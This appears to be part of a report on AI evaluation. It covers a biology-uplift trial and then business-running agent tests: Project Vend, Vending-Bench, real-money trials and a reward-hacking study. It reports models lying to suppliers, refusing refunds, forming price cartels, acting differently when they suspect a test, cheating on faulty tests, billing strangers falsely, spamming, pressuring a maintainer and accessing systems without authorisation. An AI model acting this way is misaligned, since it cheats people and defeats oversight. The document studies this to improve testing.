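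Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Models like these had outperformed experts on written biology tests, so the trial gives reason to doubt that high scores on such tests mean a model will help novices in practice. It doesn't show that the models were useless, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would have required roughly 630 participants. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues later added an analysis combining all five tasks, which estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

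The trial also revealed problems that a written test would miss. Models often gave wrong answers in a task that involved choosing DNA fragments, and novices may not know enough to spot such mistakes. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The trial set out partly to measure the effects of weak elicitation, because a real novice would have the same difficulties, but the result is a poor guide to what someone skilled at using AI could achieve.

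This evidence is expensive. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or about 22,600 hours in total. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, their pay would exceed $450,000, before the cost of staff and a secure laboratory. The trial is also slow compared with a test that runs in days. The results appeared in February 2026, and far more capable models have since replaced those in the study.

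Some of the trial's funding came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members might prefer to hear that AI gives novices little help. Its representative sat on the advisory board that authorised publication, but Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct. The researchers registered the main outcome before the trial began, which made it harder to choose a convenient measure later.

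A trial can also test forecasts within months. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, five times the actual figure. Superforecasters said 16% and virologists 40%, though the groups were too small for firm comparisons. These forecasters expected AI to help novices far more than it did. The 2025 panel had instead underestimated AI, expecting it to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a written test, so no single correction for optimism or pessimism about AI would have fixed both errors.

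Parry and colleagues also asked how the trial affected the forecasters' estimates of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median forecaster would put the risk at 0.7%. Researchers could check the success rates by running that trial, but inferring a 0.7% risk from them would still require judgement.

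## What agents that handle money reveal about alignment

Benchmarks, bounties and contests mostly measure capability, which is what a model can do. Alignment is whether the model does what its principals, the people it acts for, want, and follows the rules while doing it. A misaligned agent can neglect its owner's interests, for instance by giving stock away, which lowers profit. It can also cheat other people for its owner's benefit, which may raise profit.

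### A shop in Anthropic's office

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model had to keep the shop stocked, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. It lost money. Anthropic later wrote that employees goaded the model into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, far below cost, and that it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

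The loss doesn't show whether the failure was one of capability or alignment. The model may not have seen that the customers were taking advantage of it, or it may have seen this and put pleasing them ahead of its owner's profit. The trial was also partly simulated. Anthropic had Andon Labs act as the wholesaler without telling the model, and gave the model an email tool that sent no real emails.

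The second phase used newer models, better tools and an AI "chief executive" that set goals and approved strategies. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. The business made a profit and spread to three cities, but so much changed at once that nobody can say which change was responsible. People could still manipulate the shopkeeper. A similar machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom started with $1,000, acquired a PlayStation, wine and a live fish, and went broke, Futurism reports. One reporter had shown the machine a forged set of board minutes that suspended all for-profit sales.

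### A simulated year of vending machines

Andon Labs' benchmark Vending-Bench 2 replaces the shop with a simulation. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. Some suppliers are adversarial, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Only the final bank balance counts, and the prompt tells the model to do whatever it takes to maximise it. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other.

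The table combines average balances over six solo runs with the conduct described in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games |
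| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected cartels |

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

Some individual lies did get the models lower prices. Claude Opus 5.5 was buying sodas at $1.35 each when it told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00, and the new supplier matched the invented price. The earlier Opus 4.6 got a 40% discount after falsely telling a supplier that it bought exclusively from them, according to the website Claude World. The model also listed "refund avoidance" among its successful strategies for the year. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that Opus 4.6 set a record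 of $8,017.59, but readers can't tell from that figure how the model earned it.

Dishonesty doesn't explain the ranking, since the top scorer never lied. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that lied to a supplier and fixed prices, yet made less than Opus 4.7 and lost to both of its rivals in the arena. Opus 4.8 had given up deception, though not price-fixing, and also made less than Opus 4.7. Its low score reflects incompetence at least as much as honesty. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and often left its machine mostly empty.

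The schemes in the arena were more elaborate. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a game in July 2026 in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to sell drinks for no less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the lower price, Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty. Management sent every complainant the same noncommittal reply and never intervened.

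TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, while its rivals broke two and one, and that it paid $8.54 in refunds across six runs. The model also named the American law against price-fixing and carried on. A real company that did this could face fines and lawsuits, so the simulated balance probably overstates what such a strategy would earn its owner.

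These counts come from few runs. In a separate set of simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collusion, a gap that large in either direction would arise about 10% of the time. Opus 5.5 formed no cartels in four arena games, but that alone rules out only a true rate above 53% per game at 95% confidence. It also considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, which is better evidence, although decisions within one game are not independent.

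### Did the models know it was a simulation?

Some models clearly knew they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Such a model may behave better when it believes that real people would suffer. But awareness of the simulation can also make a model's conduct look better than it is. Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude because it thought the simulation might penalise it, and Andon Labs found that its restraint seemed to come from fear of consequences rather than ethics. An agent that behaves well for that reason may stop when it thinks nobody is checking.

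Recognising the test can also distort a model's capability score, and in one case this form of contamination lowered the score instead of raising it. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 remembered the benchmark's paper, including that each product has a set price sensitivity. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy and customers' complaints were staged. It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and ranked 12th.

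### With real money

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which AI models engaged in misconduct even when handling real money. Seven models each got $300, an unlocked computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. After email providers blocked Qwen 3.8's bulk messages, it sent strangers invoices for over $12,000 of work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and bombarded them with email.

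None of the seven agents earned anything, so revenue doesn't distinguish the one that billed strangers for made-up work from one that slept for more than 40 hours.

Andon Labs set stricter rules for Make Me a Million-Bench, which launched 15 businesses on 30 November 2026 and ran them for 77 hours. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each had five, with $1,000 per business. The rules included easy refunds and a ban on contacting strangers to sell to them (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

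All 15 businesses lost money. Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Claude made 11 of the 12 sales and came second, with an average loss of $203, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). Gemini lost an average of $256, based on the individual results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. An agent that left its $1,000 untouched would have beaten them all, and Astra had worked out that doing nothing was the most profitable plan. Ranking models by profit over three days therefore rewarded them for not trying. Profit was a poor measure of which model could find customers, and it did not measure how the models treated customers.

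The two trials used different models, budgets and rules, so they can't show whether the rules improved conduct. They also don't isolate the effect of real money. To do that, a tester would have to give the same model the same instructions in a real shop and in a simulated copy. Even then, the model might not believe the real shop was real. If it treated actual customers as part of a simulation and used Fable 5's excuse for not paying, real people would lose money.

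### Who bears the harm

Bottleneck Labs lost nearly $3,200, mostly on the cost of running the models. It had chosen to take that risk, but the people who received the 2,797 spam emails and $12,431 in false invoices had not agreed to take part. The lab limited the damage by voiding the invoices immediately and disabling the accounts. Trading trials pose less risk to people who haven't agreed to it, because those on the other side have chosen to trade and the organisers can cap positions, as Prediction Arena did.

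Agents can harm strangers in other ways too. Anthropic (2026) describes an agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer to pressure them into reversing their rejection of its code. Anthropic has also disclosed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems, including during evaluations of the models' hacking skills, where no money was at stake.

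### How a contest can create cheating

Scoring a contest by outcome may encourage the behaviour that a tester hopes to measure. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Vaid told the agents to report any task they could not complete and not to write code just to satisfy the test. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

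Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' work. An automatic check had labelled each piece of work accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The two groups might have differed in other ways, since the agents produced the record themselves. But in a later experiment, Vaid planted the cheats. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1.

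The 44% is striking because those agents had seen no cheating. Vaid traced much of the effect to one sentence saying that code that passes the visible tests counts as accepted. After reading it, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence.

Any contest that ranks entrants by profit sends a similar message, and if entrants can watch each other, they can also learn which tricks work. The measured rate of cheating therefore depends partly on the rules and on who else enters. Publicly disqualifying cheats may not stop the cheating. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw a cheat still cheated.

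The comparison with markets is limited because Vaid's agents had no money at stake and could not pass honestly, whereas a trader or shopkeeper can usually make an honest profit. The findings also vary by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Newer models may be more resistant in general. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less on complex tasks.

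### The case for temptation

Someone who wants to know whether an agent is honest has to observe it when it could gain by lying. On this view, a contest is a useful test because it puts the agent under pressure. Researchers usually rely instead on scripted scenarios that make misconduct attractive, but a capable model may notice that the situation is contrived. Running a business with real gains creates the temptation without an invented scenario.

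According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Anthropic announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, and within days news spread that it had lied and broken truces in the arena. Vaid's results also show clearer differences between models under pressure. Most GPT-5.6 Luna agents looked honest when working alone, and they differed visibly from Opus 5.5 only once a cheat had been accepted.

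Yet Opus 5.5, which followed the rule every time in Vaid's study, lied to suppliers in Vending-Bench. One explanation is that Vaid's prompt explicitly prohibited cheating, while Vending-Bench instructs the model to do whatever it takes. A model could reasonably treat the simulation as a game like poker, where bluffing is allowed. A counterargument is that developers want models to stay honest even when their instructions don't demand it, so a prompt that leaves room for dishonesty is a fair test. Some prompts also include threats. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an arena prompt that threatened less profitable agents with shutdown.

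A tester can identify much of what causes an agent's misconduct by changing one condition at a time. If a model lies when told to do whatever it takes but stops when told to deal honestly, the owner can fix the problem by adding the instruction to be honest to the prompt. If it still lies, it is disobeying instructions for profit. Running the same business with and without rivals would show how much of the misconduct comes from competition.

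### What to record besides profit

Andon Labs tracks misbehaviour, such as deception and scams, separately from performance in its real vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines, with over $14,000 in sales to more than 500 users. A separate record is necessary because misconduct can be too small to show up in the accounts. A model that refused 20 valid refunds of $5 each would add $100 to its balance, but the margin of error on GPT-6 Astra's score in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is more than $1,000.

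The tester should write down the rules in advance and compare the number of breaches with the number of opportunities to break them. Andon Labs' definition of a lie is a good start for measuring honesty towards suppliers, customers and rivals. Reviewers who don't know which model they are judging should apply it to every run or a random sample. A single run can contain thousands of messages, and a developer that wants a clean record has a reason to search them lightly, just as it may test lightly for dangerous capabilities.

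An agent's behaviour is most informative when profit and instructions conflict. A tester can create such conflicts, for example by telling the agent to honour all valid refund claims and then varying the amount from $2 to $200. If the agent pays the small claims and refuses the large ones, the results show roughly how much money it takes to make it disobey, which its final balance could not show.

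When the business is real, the tester can hold outgoing invoices and mass emails until a person has checked them. The record would then include Qwen's attempt to bill strangers, but the strangers would not receive the invoices. Checking every message would be slow, but only messages to people who have not agreed to take part need checking. The delay might still lead a model to suspect a test.
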